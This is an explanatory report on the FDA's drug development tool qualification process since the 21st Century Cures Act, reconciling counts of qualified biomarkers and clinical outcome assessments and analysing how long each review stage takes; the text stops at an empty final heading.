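# How fast the FDA has qualified biomarkers and clinical outcome assessments since the 21st Century Cures Act

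## What is FDA qualification, and what did the Cures Act change?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States, largely based on measurements from clinical trials, such as blood tests, scans, questionnaires and records of when patients died. Qualification is the FDA's public conclusion that anyone developing a drug can rely on a particular measuring tool for a stated purpose. The agency calls such a tool a drug development tool. The FDA began qualifying tools in 2007 under a program it had created itself. Congress wrote the process into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and few tools have completed it since.

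### The tools and their uses

Most of the tools are biomarkers or clinical outcome assessments, though the FDA also runs a program for animal models. A biomarker is an objectively measurable characteristic of the body that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. The FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification* groups biomarkers by use into seven categories: susceptibility or risk, diagnostic, monitoring, prognostic, predictive, pharmacodynamic or response (whether the body has reacted to a drug), and safety. Plasma fibrinogen, a clotting protein in the blood, is a prognostic biomarker when researchers use it to identify people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a progressive lung disease, who are at high risk of a flare-up or death.

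A clinical outcome assessment (COA) measures how a patient feels, functions or survives, which a biomarker by definition does not. The Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire (KCCQ), for example, asks people with heart failure about their symptoms, their physical and social limitations and their quality of life. Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025), in *Has FDA’s Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, distinguish COAs by where the answer comes from. It can come from the patient, as with the KCCQ, from a clinician, from another observer such as a parent, or from a standardized task that the patient performs.

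An endpoint is the result researchers use to judge whether a drug worked. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, the FDA approves drugs for hypertension because they lower blood pressure, without requiring each company to count strokes and heart attacks. Congress recognized two kinds of surrogate in section 507 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Qualification of drug development tools*. A surrogate known to predict clinical benefit can support ordinary approval, while one that is only reasonably likely to predict it can support accelerated approval, an earlier route to market for drugs that treat serious diseases.

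The FDA qualifies a tool only for a specific context of use, meaning the purpose, population and conditions for which developers may rely on it. The FDA's *Context of Use* gives a short format for biomarkers, a category followed by a use. The context can be narrow. For example, the FDA qualified a baseline measurement of fibrinogen as a prognostic biomarker for choosing high-risk COPD patients to enter trials. A company that enrolls these patients can expect a higher rate of flare-ups and deaths, so its trial needs fewer participants. The qualification doesn't cover using a fall in fibrinogen to prove that a drug works. The FDA decides case by case on any use outside the stated one.

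### What a drug developer gets

Once the FDA has qualified a tool, anyone may use it in the qualified context to support a drug application or a trial of an experimental drug. According to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs*, the agency generally does not need to reconsider whether the tool is suitable. The main attraction is that a company can rely on the FDA's earlier decision even if it had no part in qualifying the tool.

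Under section 507, qualification does not change the standard of evidence for approving a drug, so each company still has to show that its own product is safe and effective. The FDA qualifies the biomarker, not a particular laboratory test for it. According to the FDA's *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program*, a company may use any validated test that measures the biomarker about as reliably as the original method did. The FDA can modify or rescind a qualification if new information undermines it.

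Nobody has to qualify a tool before using it. The FDA recognizes three routes to acceptance: review within an individual drug's application, established clinical use, and qualification. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first route as the most common for novel biomarkers. Clinical outcome measures can also be used without qualification. For example, the developers of the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire (KCCQ) published it in 2000, and Yang and colleagues found that companies used it as supporting evidence for eplerenone in 2003 and for several later heart drugs before the FDA qualified it in April 2020. Qualification extends acceptance beyond a single drug's application. When FDA reviewers accept a measure within one application, their acceptance covers only that application, and the next company may have to justify the measure again.

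### From a voluntary program to a statute

The FDA proposed a qualification program in its 2004 and 2006 Critical Path reports on modernizing drug development, and Collins and colleagues date the start of biomarker qualification to 2007. The FDA's *DDT Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, which predates the Cures Act, describes a loose two-stage process. In the first stage, "consultation and advice", a team of FDA staff went back and forth with the submitter over study designs and data. In the second, the team reviewed a final package and recommended a decision, which the director of the FDA's drug center signed. The agency then published the decision as guidance, along with its supporting documents. By 2014 the FDA had added a letter of intent before these stages, so part of the sequence that Congress adopted two years later already existed.

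Section 3011 of the Cures Act created section 507 and the current three-step process. A requestor (the person, company or consortium that wants the tool qualified) submits a letter of intent (LOI), then a qualification plan (QP), then a full qualification package (FQP). The FDA must accept each of the first two before the requestor can move on. The main change was the QP, in which the requestor now has to write down how it will fill the gaps in its evidence. The FDA has to formally accept or decline that plan.

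Congress also made the process public. The U.S. Code requires the FDA to update its website at least twice a year with each submission's stage, the date that stage last changed, the submission itself with its data, and the agency's written decision. Before the Act, outsiders could read the supporting documents for a tool after the FDA had qualified it. Now they can also follow projects still under way and read the letters in which the FDA turns submissions down. The FDA does not have to publish trade secrets in drug applications. In practice, according to its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Process*, the agency posts the requestor's own summary of each submission with the decision letter. Collins and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both took their dates from the resulting database.

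The Act also allows the FDA to prioritize an FQP based on the severity, rarity or prevalence of the disease and the lack of other treatments, or because the FDA or outside experts have identified the tool as a public health priority. The agency may consult research consortia and other outside experts on its reviews.

Congress set no deadline for any review. It told the FDA to issue guidance with "reasonable timeframes" and gave the agency three years to produce a draft. The final version, *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools*, came out in November 2020, almost four years after the Act.

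### The three stages in order

A project starts with the LOI, a concise document that describes the tool, the need it would meet in drug development, the proposed context of use and the scientific rationale. Requestors can ask for a meeting before submitting it, and the FDA recommends that they bring a draft.

When an LOI arrives, FDA staff first carry out a reviewability assessment (the "initial assessment" of the 2020 guidance) to see whether the submission is complete and understandable. According to a footnote in the guidance, they also evaluate the strength of the supporting data and the project's public health priority, among other things. If the submission falls short, the agency lists the deficiencies and recommends that the requestor revise and resubmit. If it passes, the agency issues a "reviewable memorandum", and the review clock starts on the date of that memorandum. The FDA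 sets no target time for the assessment because, the FDA says, submissions vary too much in content, quality and complexity. A submission can therefore spend weeks or months at the agency before the review clock starts.

A qualification review team then examines the submission in depth. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026) lists the team's members: a lead and a project manager from the qualification program, doctors and scientists from the relevant clinical divisions, statisticians, toxicologists, clinical pharmacologists, and staff from the FDA's device and biologics centers. Outside experts can join when the subject requires it. The team may also ask the requestor for more information. In ISTAND, a program for tools that are neither biomarkers nor COAs, such a request pauses the review.

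The review team makes a recommendation, but the decision belongs to the Drug Development Tool Committee, which includes experts and senior managers from the FDA's drug and biologics centers. The committee considers the submission's scientific merit, whether the tool meets a need, whether the information and resources exist to finish the project, and whether the tool is practical in a clinical trial. Because staff are limited, the FDA applies further criteria to COAs. According to its *Clinical Outcome Assessment (COA) Qualification Program*, the agency considers whether the lack of a good measure has stalled or slowed drug development, whether other efforts are already under way in the disease, and whether the requestor is willing to change the tool if research calls for it.

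The FDA then sends the requestor a determination letter with its decision to accept or not accept the submission and its recommendations. A requestor whose submission is not accepted can address the FDA's criticisms and resubmit, but cannot go on to the next stage without an acceptance.

In the QP, the requestor describes the data it already has, what remains unknown, and how it will collect and analyze the data still needed. Where appropriate, the plan includes full study protocols, with an estimate of how long the work will take. The FDA puts the plan through the same assessment, team review and committee decision as the LOI. Once the plan is accepted, the requestor knows which evidence the agency expects to see, but acceptance does not guarantee qualification because the study results may not support it.

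The requestor then carries out the plan and assembles the FQP, a much larger submission that contains the protocols and reports of every study, the statistical analysis plans, the program files for the main analyses and usually the data on each subject. After another round of review, the committee can qualify the tool for the proposed context of use, qualify it for a modified one, or decline to qualify it. If the committee declines, the requestor can revise the package or start again with a new LOI.

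Projects can also end in withdrawal. The requestor normally decides this, but the FDA may treat a project as withdrawn when progress stops or the requestor has long ignored the agency's requests for an update. Until it is withdrawn, a dormant project can look much like an active one in the public database.

### What the review targets cover

Under its 2020 guidance, the FDA aims to review an LOI within 3 months, a QP within 6 months and an FQP within 10 months, with each period counted from the reviewable memorandum. Reasner and colleagues presented the same targets in April 2026. They add up to 19 months of review for a project that passes each stage at the first attempt. The guidance does not bind the FDA, which reserves the right to take longer over a low-priority FQP, and reviews have often overrun the targets.

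The 19 months also exclude the requestor's own work. A requestor faces no deadline for submitting a QP after the FDA accepts its LOI, or for submitting an FQP after that. In its guidance, the FDA describes these intervals as "largely under the requestor's control". The FDA also charges no application fee, as its *Biomarker Qualification Program Submission Frequently Asked Questions* confirms for biomarkers and Yang and colleagues report for the program as a whole. A requestor can therefore leave an accepted LOI idle for years without missing a deadline or paying a fee.

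Drug applications fall under a different law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Companies pay fees, and in return the FDA commits to performance goals, including target times for its decisions on new drugs. Congress renews PDUFA every five years, and the current version, PDUFA VII, began in fiscal year 2023.

### Legacy and section 507 projects

The Cures Act became law on December 13, 2016. In the FDA's *Status of Biomarker Qualification Submissions*, legacy projects are those submitted before the Act, and section 507 projects are those submitted under the new process. The agency's database includes both, but the rules on public posting apply only to submissions the FDA received after the Act, so legacy records are less complete. For example, Yang and colleagues found no review dates for 22 COAs from before December 2016.

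The FDA moved unfinished legacy projects into the new process through transition plans, so they did not have to start over. Collins and colleagues treat these plans as separate from the three formal stages. Some tools therefore began under the old process and were qualified after the Act. For example, the KCCQ's requestor submitted it in December 2015, and the FDA qualified it in April 2020. It counts as a tool qualified since the Cures Act, but it did not go all the way from LOI to qualification under section 507.

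## How many biomarkers and outcome assessments have been qualified?

By July 31, 2026, the FDA had qualified 11 biomarkers and 10 COAs since its program began in 2007. It qualified 13 of those 21, five biomarkers and eight COAs, after the Cures Act became law. No single source gives the figure of 13, which comes from combining the FDA's running totals, two studies of its project database and several announcements. These sources contradict each other in places.

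### The FDA's own totals

The FDA publishes totals for each of its qualification programs twice a year. The FDA (2026) reports that it had qualified 20 tools by January 1, 2026: 11 biomarkers, eight COAs and one animal model. Another 151 projects were in development, including 63 biomarkers and 67 COAs. The agency places each project at the stage of the last submission it accepted, so a project whose QP is still under review counts as an LOI project. Of the projects in development, 53 biomarkers and 57 COAs were at the LOI stage, and the other ten in each program were at the QP stage.

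*FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026) reports 22 qualified tools in the next update, which ran to July 31, 2026. COAs had risen from eight to ten, and biomarkers remained at 11. The article is an AI-assisted trade report, but its figures are consistent with each other and with the January ones. Projects in development rose from 151 to 160 because the ISTAND program grew from 16 projects to 27. If the combined total includes every ISTAND project, the other programs shrank by two, which would be explained by two COAs leaving development once they were qualified.

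Congress also ordered a one-off report, the FDA's *21st Century Cures Act Report Regarding the Qualification Process under Section 507*, which covers December 13, 2016 to December 13, 2021. In those five years, requestors submitted 118 letters of intent, 51 qualification plans and seven full qualification packages. The FDA accepted 63 of the requests, used outside scientific experts on three, and qualified two biomarkers and four clinical outcome assessments.

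These figures pool every type of tool. The ratio of 51 plans to 63 accepted letters, about four in five, may not be the share of accepted projects that went on to write a plan. The FDA counted all plans submitted in the period, and some may have come from legacy projects or been second attempts.

Yang and colleagues found that requestors had submitted all the qualified COAs before the Act, and Collins and colleagues describe all the biomarkers qualified by mid-2025 as products of the legacy process. On that evidence, none of the six qualified tools came from the 118 letters, so no letter had led to a qualified tool by December 2021.

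### Two counts from the project database

Collins and colleagues at Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy organization, looked up every biomarker project in the FDA's public database as of July 1, 2025. They recorded each project's latest submission, status, dates and type of biomarker. When a rejected plan was followed by a new one, they used the last dates. They counted projects rather than documents, so resubmissions do not inflate their totals.

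Collins and colleagues found 99 projects, of which the FDA had accepted 61 (62%). Of those 61, 30 were still at the letter of intent stage, 18 had reached the qualification plan stage, eight were qualified, and five were legacy projects with transition plans. Four of the 61 had been withdrawn or rescinded. Safety biomarkers, which indicate possible harm from a drug, were the most common kind, with 18 accepted projects and four of the eight qualifications. Only five projects proposed a surrogate endpoint, and none of those had been qualified.

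The 61 accepted projects seem inconsistent with the FDA's count six months later. Subtracting the four withdrawn projects and the 11 biomarkers qualified by January 2026 leaves 46 in development, but the FDA counted 63. New projects probably don't explain the gap of 17, because Collins and colleagues found only 12 accepted projects submitted since the guidance of November 2020. More likely, the two counts use different definitions of an accepted project, perhaps because they treat legacy projects differently, though neither source confirms this. The counts of qualified biomarkers do agree, since the eight qualified by July 2025 and the three added late that year make 11. The share of projects completed is therefore less certain than the number completed.

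For COAs, Yang and colleagues, from the drug company Genentech and Howard University, combined data from the FDA's COA web pages and the same database, up to October 10, 2024. They took dates from the database and the FDA's determination letters. Anyone repeating this work would have to rely on the database, because the FDA's older table of pending projects, *Clinical Outcome Assessments (COA) Qualification Program Submissions*, has not been updated since July 2021.

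Yang and colleagues found 86 clinical outcome assessments (COAs), of which the FDA had qualified seven (8%) and refused one at the last stage. Public-private partnerships had submitted 37 of the 86, academics 36 and private companies 13. Patient-reported questionnaires made up 52 of the 86 and all seven of the qualified COAs. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the 86 the FDA had accepted into the program, so their 8% is comparable with the 8% of listed biomarker projects that Collins and colleagues found had been qualified (eight of 99), rather than the 13% of accepted projects (eight of 61).

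### Where the sources conflict

Collins and colleagues write that the FDA qualified seven of the eight biomarkers before the Act. The FDA's five-year report names two qualified afterwards. One, covered in BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (October 2018), is a panel of six urine biomarkers for detecting kidney injury in early trials. The other is a monitoring biomarker for malaria. Researchers testing a malaria vaccine or drug sometimes infect healthy volunteers on purpose, and they use the biomarker to decide when to start treatment.

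The FDA's version is almost certainly right. Collins and colleagues list one monitoring biomarker among the eight, which matches the malaria tool, and four safety biomarkers, which could include the kidney panel. If both are among the eight, at most six can predate the Act. The study also dates the latest of the eight to 2018, so the malaria decision would have come by then.

*The Biomarker Qualification Program*, Friends of Cancer Research's summary of the study, describes all eight biomarkers as reviewed before the Act set up the three-stage process. But the FDA qualified the kidney panel almost two years after the Act, so the description can be true only of how the projects entered the program, not of when the FDA finished reviewing them.

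The FDA's five-year report seems to undercount COAs by mistake. It lists four qualified between December 2016 and December 2021 but leaves out the KCCQ, a heart-failure questionnaire qualified in April 2020. The KCCQ is in the agency's list of completed tools, *Qualified Clinical Outcome Assessments (COA)*. Its legacy status cannot explain the omission, since the four COAs in the report were legacy projects too. Including the KCCQ, the FDA qualified five COAs in those five years, and seven tools in total.

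The count also depends on whether related measures are counted separately or together. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit that brings drug companies together to develop shared tools, has requested more COA qualifications than anyone else. C-Path (2026) describes a fatigue questionnaire as its sixth qualified outcome assessment, but it would be the fifth under the FDA's numbering. The numbers differ because C-Path counts its daytime and nighttime asthma diaries as two measures, while the FDA qualified them together under one project number.

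### The tools qualified since the Act

The FDA qualified no biomarkers between 2018 and late 2025, then qualified three in six weeks. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* lists all three, and the dates come from FDA documents.

The earliest was glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), an enzyme in the blood that helps doctors detect liver injury. Muscle diseases such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy can also raise the results of standard liver tests, and GLDH helps distinguish liver injury from muscle disease. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), its letter to C-Path, is dated November 12.

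On December 8, the FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified AIM-NASH, an AI system that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a form of fatty liver disease. AIM-NASH is software, but its developer, PathAI (2025), took it through the biomarker program, so it counts among the 11. On December 19, the FDA (2025) qualified bone mineral density at the hip as a surrogate endpoint for trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. According to Pink Sheet, it was the first surrogate endpoint qualified through the program.

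The FDA's list doesn't name the newest COAs. It includes only the seven that Yang and colleagues found, the last of which was qualified in December 2020. The FDA's January 2026 totals include an eighth, qualified during 2025, and the total has since risen to ten. Deo reports two new COAs in the 12 months to July 2026. Those are the two added since January, so the eighth must have been qualified before August 2025.

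One of the two from 2026 may be the PROMIS Fatigue Short Form 10a, a questionnaire for people with rheumatoid arthritis. C-Path announced its qualification on August 18, 2026, without giving the date of the FDA's decision. If the decision came after July 31, the COA total is at least 11, and the number of tools qualified since the Act is at least 14.

| Tool | Type | Use | Date of qualification |
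|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring biomarker for malaria | Biomarker | Timing treatment in deliberately infected volunteers | No later than 2018 |
| Symptoms of Major Depressive Disorder Scale | COA | Symptoms of depression | November 27, 2017 |
| Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Symptom Assessment Questionnaire | COA | Symptoms of lung cancer | April 4, 2018 |
| Panel of six urine biomarkers | Biomarker | Kidney injury in healthy volunteers | By October 2018 |
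| Asthma Daytime and Nighttime Symptom Diaries | COA | Symptoms of asthma | March 28, 2019 |
| Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire | COA | Symptoms and limitations in heart failure | April 9, 2020 |
| Diary for Irritable Bowel Syndrome Symptoms – Constipation | COA | Bowel symptoms | December 18, 2020 |
| Unidentified COA | COA | Unknown | January to July 2025 |
| Glutamate dehydrogenase | Biomarker | Liver injury in people with muscle disease | November 12, 2025 |
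| AIM-NASH | Biomarker | Scoring of liver biopsies | Announced December 8, 2025 |
| Bone mineral density at the hip | Biomarker | Surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis | December 19, 2025 |
| Two COAs, possibly including the PROMIS Fatigue Short Form 10a | COA | Fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis, for the PROMIS form | January to July 2026 |

The eight older tools are six biomarkers, including fibrinogen, and two COPD questionnaires. Yang and colleagues report that the FDA qualified the questionnaires in January 2014 and March 2016.

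The FDA qualified 13 tools after December 2016. That count is a fair measure of the agency's output but a poor measure of the process Congress created, because the seven tools qualified from 2017 to 2020 had all entered the program under the old rules. By the end of 2024, the FDA had not qualified any tool that both entered the program after the Act and passed every stage.

There are now between one and six such tools. AIM-NASH is almost certainly one of them, because Pink Sheet reports that its qualification process took five years, which means it began around 2020. GLDH went through at least the last two stages under section 507. The FDA completed its review of the GLDH qualification plan in May 2020 (*Qualification Plan Determination*, 2020), and the full qualification package followed in 2023. Determining the exact number would require the entry dates for hip bone density and the three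 recent COAs.

### What became of the recent COA packages

Yearly counts published by FDA staff (Reasner and colleagues) add up to 80 letters of intent, 57 qualification plans and 11 full qualification packages for clinical outcome assessments from 2019 to 2025. Interest seems to have fallen, since 40 of the 80 letters arrived in 2019 and 2020. Qualification plans peaked at 15 in 2020 and dropped to four in 2025.

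The FDA received nine of the 11 FQPs from 2021 onward: two in 2021, one in 2022, four in 2023, none in 2024 and two in 2025. But it qualified no COAs from 2021 to 2024. Yang and colleagues found one refusal, of a COA whose requestor had first approached the program in November 2015. They could not determine why the FDA turned it down after it had passed the earlier stages.

C-Path is the best source on packages still under review, because it reports on its own projects every year. *Patient-Centered Evidence (PCE) Consortium Update* (Eremenco, 2026) reports that the FDA found the package for the rheumatoid arthritis questionnaire reviewable in December 2023. C-Path answered five requests for information about it in 2025. The review was still open in April 2026, and C-Path announced the qualification four months later.

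C-Path submitted a second FQP, for a questionnaire on fatigue in multiple sclerosis, in July 2025 and a third, on physical function in the same disease, in February 2026. It aimed to submit a fourth, for a symptom diary for irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhea, by mid-2026.

Three or four of the nine packages probably ended in the qualifications of 2025 and 2026, depending on whether the July total already included the arthritis questionnaire. Another may be the one the FDA refused, and another is the fatigue questionnaire for multiple sclerosis. The remaining three or four have no published outcome. They could be under review, or the FDA could have sent them back as incomplete. If it sent one back, a later package in the same count may be for the same tool. Requestors also asked to withdraw three COA submissions between 2021 and 2025, but Reasner and colleagues do not say at what stage.

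### How far projects get

Resubmissions matter more for QPs than for FQPs. From 2019 to 2023, requestors sent the FDA 46 QPs for COAs. Yang and colleagues, whose data start two years earlier and end ten months later, could measure the length of only ten completed QP reviews. The FDA received 59 LOIs in the same five years, and the study timed 38 LOI reviews. Missing dates may explain part of the difference for QPs. Repeat submissions and plans that never got past the reviewability assessment probably explain much of the rest. In April 2026, for example, three of C-Path's QPs were still waiting for that assessment, the oldest since March 2023.

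Biomarker requestors resubmit too. The FDA's letter on GLDH refers to the package as "FQP-2", which suggests that it was the second one.

The database studies, by contrast, miss packages the FDA has not yet decided on. Collins and colleagues count eight biomarkers at the FQP stage in July 2025, all of them qualified. But the FDA had held the GLDH package since December 2023, so their count must place GLDH at an earlier stage. Yang and colleagues likewise count eight COAs at the end of the process, seven qualified and one refused, although the FDA already had the arthritis questionnaire's package. Both studies therefore understate how many projects had submitted their final evidence.

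Adding the three biomarkers qualified in late 2025 to the projects in Collins and colleagues raises the share qualified somewhat, to 11 of 61 accepted projects (18%), or 11 of 99 listed projects (11%). Without the six biomarkers that the FDA qualified before the Act, the share is five of 93 listed projects (about 5%). The same calculation for COAs gives eight of 84 (about 10%), if the three recently qualified COAs were already among the 86 projects that Yang and colleagues found. Both shares could rise because many of the other projects are still open.

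The table below gives the published counts by stage, with each percentage calculated from the number at the top of its column. The two middle columns count projects, while the outer columns count submissions, which may include resubmissions. Most of the qualified tools in the outer columns entered the program before the period began. The percentages in those columns are therefore ratios between stages, not the odds that a given LOI will succeed.

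The seven qualified tools in the FDA column include the KCCQ. The 26 biomarkers at the QP stage or beyond include the eight qualified ones, although those came through the older process. The count of four qualified COAs in the last column is based on the dates given earlier, because Reasner and colleagues list only submissions.

| Stage | All tools, December 2016 to December 2021 (FDA) | Biomarker projects, to July 2025 (Collins and colleagues) | COA projects, to October 2024 (Yang and colleagues) | COA submissions, 2019 to 2025 (Reasner and colleagues) |
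|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOIs submitted, or projects listed | 118 | 99 | 86 | 80 |
| Accepted into the program | 63 (53%) | 61 (62%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| QP submitted, or QP stage reached | 51 (43%) | 26 (26%) | Not reported | 57 (71%) |
| FQP submitted, or FQP stage reached | 7 (6%) | 8 (8%) | 8 (9%) | 11 (14%) |
| Qualified | 7 (6%) | 8 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 4 (5%) |

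## How long has each stage taken, and how reliable are the figures?

The FDA has often missed its target times for reviews. But the longest stage anyone has measured is the one in which the requestor prepares the qualification plan. For biomarkers, requestors submitted the plan a median of 32 months after the FDA's decision on the letter of intent. Nobody has published a sound estimate of how long a typical project takes from start to finish, because most projects are still open.

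The FDA does not publish durations, and its five-year report to Congress gives only counts. The durations below come from Collins and colleagues for biomarkers and from Yang and colleagues for clinical outcome assessments.

| Stage | FDA target | Biomarkers: median from submission (Collins and colleagues) | COAs: mean from the start of the review clock (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewability assessment | None | Included in the review times | 27 days for LOIs (45), 76 days for QPs (10), 4 days for FQPs (4) |
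| LOI review | 3 months | 6 months (43 projects) | 3.6 months (38 reviews) |
| QP development by the requestor | None | 32 months (16 projects) | Not measured |
| QP review | 6 months | 14 months (13 projects) | 8.4 months (10 reviews) |
| Studies and FQP preparation by the requestor | None | Not measured | Not measured |
| FQP review | 10 months | Not measured | 12.5 months (5 reviews) |
| First submission to qualification | None | Not measured | About 6 years (6 tools) |

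### Biomarkers

The median LOI review took 6 months, twice the target. The median was 5.1 months for the 31 projects from before the FDA issued its final guidance in November 2020, and 13.4 months for the 12 projects after it.

LOI reviews probably did slow down, but the comparison is less reliable than it looks. Collins and colleagues describe the 31 projects as accepted before the guidance and the 12 as submitted after it. *Data-Driven Insights*, a summary from their organization, Friends of Cancer Research, instead defines the later group by acceptance. If two requestors sent letters in June 2020 and the FDA accepted one after four months and the other after 14, sorting by acceptance date would put the quick review in the early group and the slow one in the late group. Reviews would seem to have slowed even though both letters arrived in the same month. Sorting by submission date can make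 later reviews look faster, because a letter sent in 2024 and still under review in July 2025 has no review time to include.

Even a real slowdown would not show that the guidance caused it, because the November 2020 targets were not new. FDA officials had proposed similar ones at a public meeting in December 2018, according to Pink Sheet's *Drug Development Tool Qualification*: three to four months for an LOI, six to eight for a QP and eight to ten for an FQP.

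The trend may also have reversed since then. Reasner and colleagues report that in ISTAND, the program for other kinds of tools, the average time to decide on an LOI fell by more than half in 2025. They do not give the averages, and nobody has published a similar comparison for biomarkers.

QP reviews seem to have become faster. The median was 14 months for all 13 plans and 11.9 months for the ten submitted after the guidance. If both medians are right, at least two of the three earlier reviews took about 14 months or longer. The apparent improvement depends entirely on those three reviews, so it may be due to chance.

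QP development time varied with the biomarker's purpose. The median was 38 months for the 11 biomarkers that measured a response to a drug or exposure, and 47 months for the four proposed as surrogate endpoints. *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* (Pagliarulo, 2025) gives 31 months for the projects that were not surrogates. Development time differed little by whether the biomarker was a molecule, a scan or a tissue sample.

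Collins and colleagues could not time the last stage because the database gave only a qualification date for the eight qualified biomarkers. Two of the biomarkers qualified since then offer some evidence of how long it takes. On March 25, 2024, ASBMR, the professional society for bone researchers, announced that the FDA had promised a ruling on bone mineral density within 10 months. The FDA qualified it on December 19, 2025, almost 21 months after the announcement. The agency also took about 23 months to review the package for GLDH, the liver enzyme, so both reviews took roughly twice the 10-month target.

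### Clinical outcome assessments

The average review time for COAs exceeded the target at all three stages. Yang and colleagues found that 28 of 60 reviews were late: 22 of 45 letters of intent, 4 of 10 qualification plans and 2 of 5 full qualification packages.

By these counts, slightly more than half of the reviews at each stage were on time, so the median review met its target even though the mean did not. A few very slow reviews account for the difference. LOI reviews ranged from 1.7 to 11.4 months, QP reviews from 2 to 23.2 months, and FQP reviews from 7.5 to 23.9 months. Excluding the slowest FQP review, the other four averaged about 9.7 months, just inside the target. If future reviews follow the same pattern, a requestor has roughly even odds of an on-time review and some risk of one that takes at least twice the target time.

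The LOI figures are also uncertain because Yang and colleagues averaged 38 review times but classified 45 reviews as on time or late, without explaining the difference. Between 16 and 23 of the 38 reviews were on time, depending on how many of the seven extra reviews were late. The median LOI review time could therefore be above or below three months.

The newest COA evidence is less favorable to the FDA. By April 2026, its review of the rheumatoid arthritis fatigue questionnaire had lasted more than 27 months, longer than any of the five FQP reviews in the study.

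### From first submission to qualification

Yang and colleagues give a total duration for six of the seven COAs qualified by October 2024. The KCCQ, a heart failure questionnaire, took the least time, at 4.3 years. One of the COPD questionnaires took 5.0 years, the diary for irritable bowel syndrome with constipation 5.6, the lung cancer questionnaire 6.7, the depression scale 7.2, and the asthma diaries 8.4. The average for the six is 6.2 years. The seventh, the other COPD questionnaire, has no clear start date.

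All six entered the program before the Cures Act, so the average describes the old process or a mixture of old and new. At least one of the start dates is also doubtful. The irritable bowel diary's listed time of 5.6 years would mean it started in about May 2015. But it is project number 5, and projects 6, 8, 9 and 17 all started in 2010 or 2011. If the FDA numbered projects roughly in order of arrival, the diary started several years before 2015 and took much longer than 5.6 years.

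For biomarkers, there are only individual cases. AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy software, took about five years. Bone mineral density took about seven, counting from its LOI. *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), gives three lengths for the bone mineral density project. The twelve years in the title start in 2013, when the researchers founded the project. The article also gives seven years for the regulatory process, starting from the 2018 LOI, and nine years for approval, with no starting point. Only the seven-year figure is comparable with the COA durations.

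### Why biomarkers look slower than COAs

In the two studies, FDA reviews took longer for biomarkers than for COAs, at 6 months against 3.6 for an LOI and 14 against 8.4 for a QP. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers measured review time.

Collins and colleagues measure review time from the date the requestor submits the document. Yang and colleagues measure it from the date the FDA declares the document reviewable, as the FDA does for its own targets. A biomarker review can therefore look late in the Collins study even though the FDA met its target. Suppose a requestor submits a QP on January 1, the FDA finds it reviewable on April 1, and the decision comes on October 1. Yang and colleagues would record six months, which meets the FDA's six-month target, but Collins and colleagues would record nine.

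Adding the average reviewability assessment time to the COA figures makes them cover roughly the same part of the process as the biomarker figures. The COA averages rise to about 4.5 months for an LOI and 10.9 months for a QP. The QP average is close to the 11.9 months for biomarker QPs submitted since the guidance, but the LOI figures still differ by about a month and a half.

If the reviewability assessment takes about as long for biomarkers as for COAs, the time before the FDA's clock starts can't fully explain the biomarker overruns. Some reviews also ran late after the clock had started. The FDA's letter about a bone-texture biomarker for osteoarthritis (FDA, 2020) shows that the agency found the LOI reviewable on September 19, 2019, and accepted it on February 25, 2020, more than five months later.

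The choice of average has the opposite effect. A few very long reviews raise a mean but barely move a median. Since the median COA review probably met its target at each stage, comparing medians with medians would again widen the COA program's apparent lead over biomarkers. Without the individual review times, nobody can say exactly how large the real difference is.

The two studies also cover different submissions. Collins and colleagues timed only projects the FDA had accepted into the program, while Yang and colleagues counted decisions to accept or deny. When a document was submitted more than once, Collins and colleagues used the last dates. Yang and colleagues don't say how they handled such cases.

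The last-date rule can count FDA review time as the requestor's development time. Suppose the FDA accepts an LOI in January 2018 and the requestor submits a QP two years later. The FDA rejects it in January 2021, the requestor submits a new version that July, and the FDA accepts it in July 2022. Under the rule, QP development took 42 months and QP review took 12. The requestor actually worked for 30 months and the FDA reviewed for 24. Collins and colleagues do not report how many of their projects had repeat submissions, so the size of this error is unknown.

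### How much of the time belongs to the FDA?

The biomarker medians give a rough breakdown of the time up to an accepted plan. The FDA's two reviews add up to 20 months and the requestor's work to 32 months, or about 60% of the total. The medians come from different sets of projects, so their sum of 52 months is not the duration of a typical project.

Neither study measured the next interval, in which the requestor carries out the plan and assembles the FQP. For GLDH, this took about three and a half years, though the requestor may have spent some of that time on an earlier version of the package.

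For COAs, the average times for the three reviews and three reviewability assessments add up to about 28 months. The six qualified tools took an average of 74 months, which leaves almost four years for everything else. The FDA accounted for some of that time, because these tools started under the old program, which had open-ended consultation between FDA staff and submitters.

Time spent on the reviewability assessment is hard to attribute to either the FDA or the requestor, because each waits for the other during their exchanges. At the 2018 meeting, Christopher Leptak, then director of the FDA's biomarker program, said that some submissions went straight through while others first needed six exchanges with the requestor, Pink Sheet reported. The same problem arises in a full review when the FDA asks for more information. The requestor's response time then counts as review time unless the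 FDA stops the review clock.

Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) recommends that the FDA report its review time separately from the requestor's development time and give reasons for delays. The agency has the dates needed to do this, while outside researchers have only those it posts.

### Missing dates and small samples

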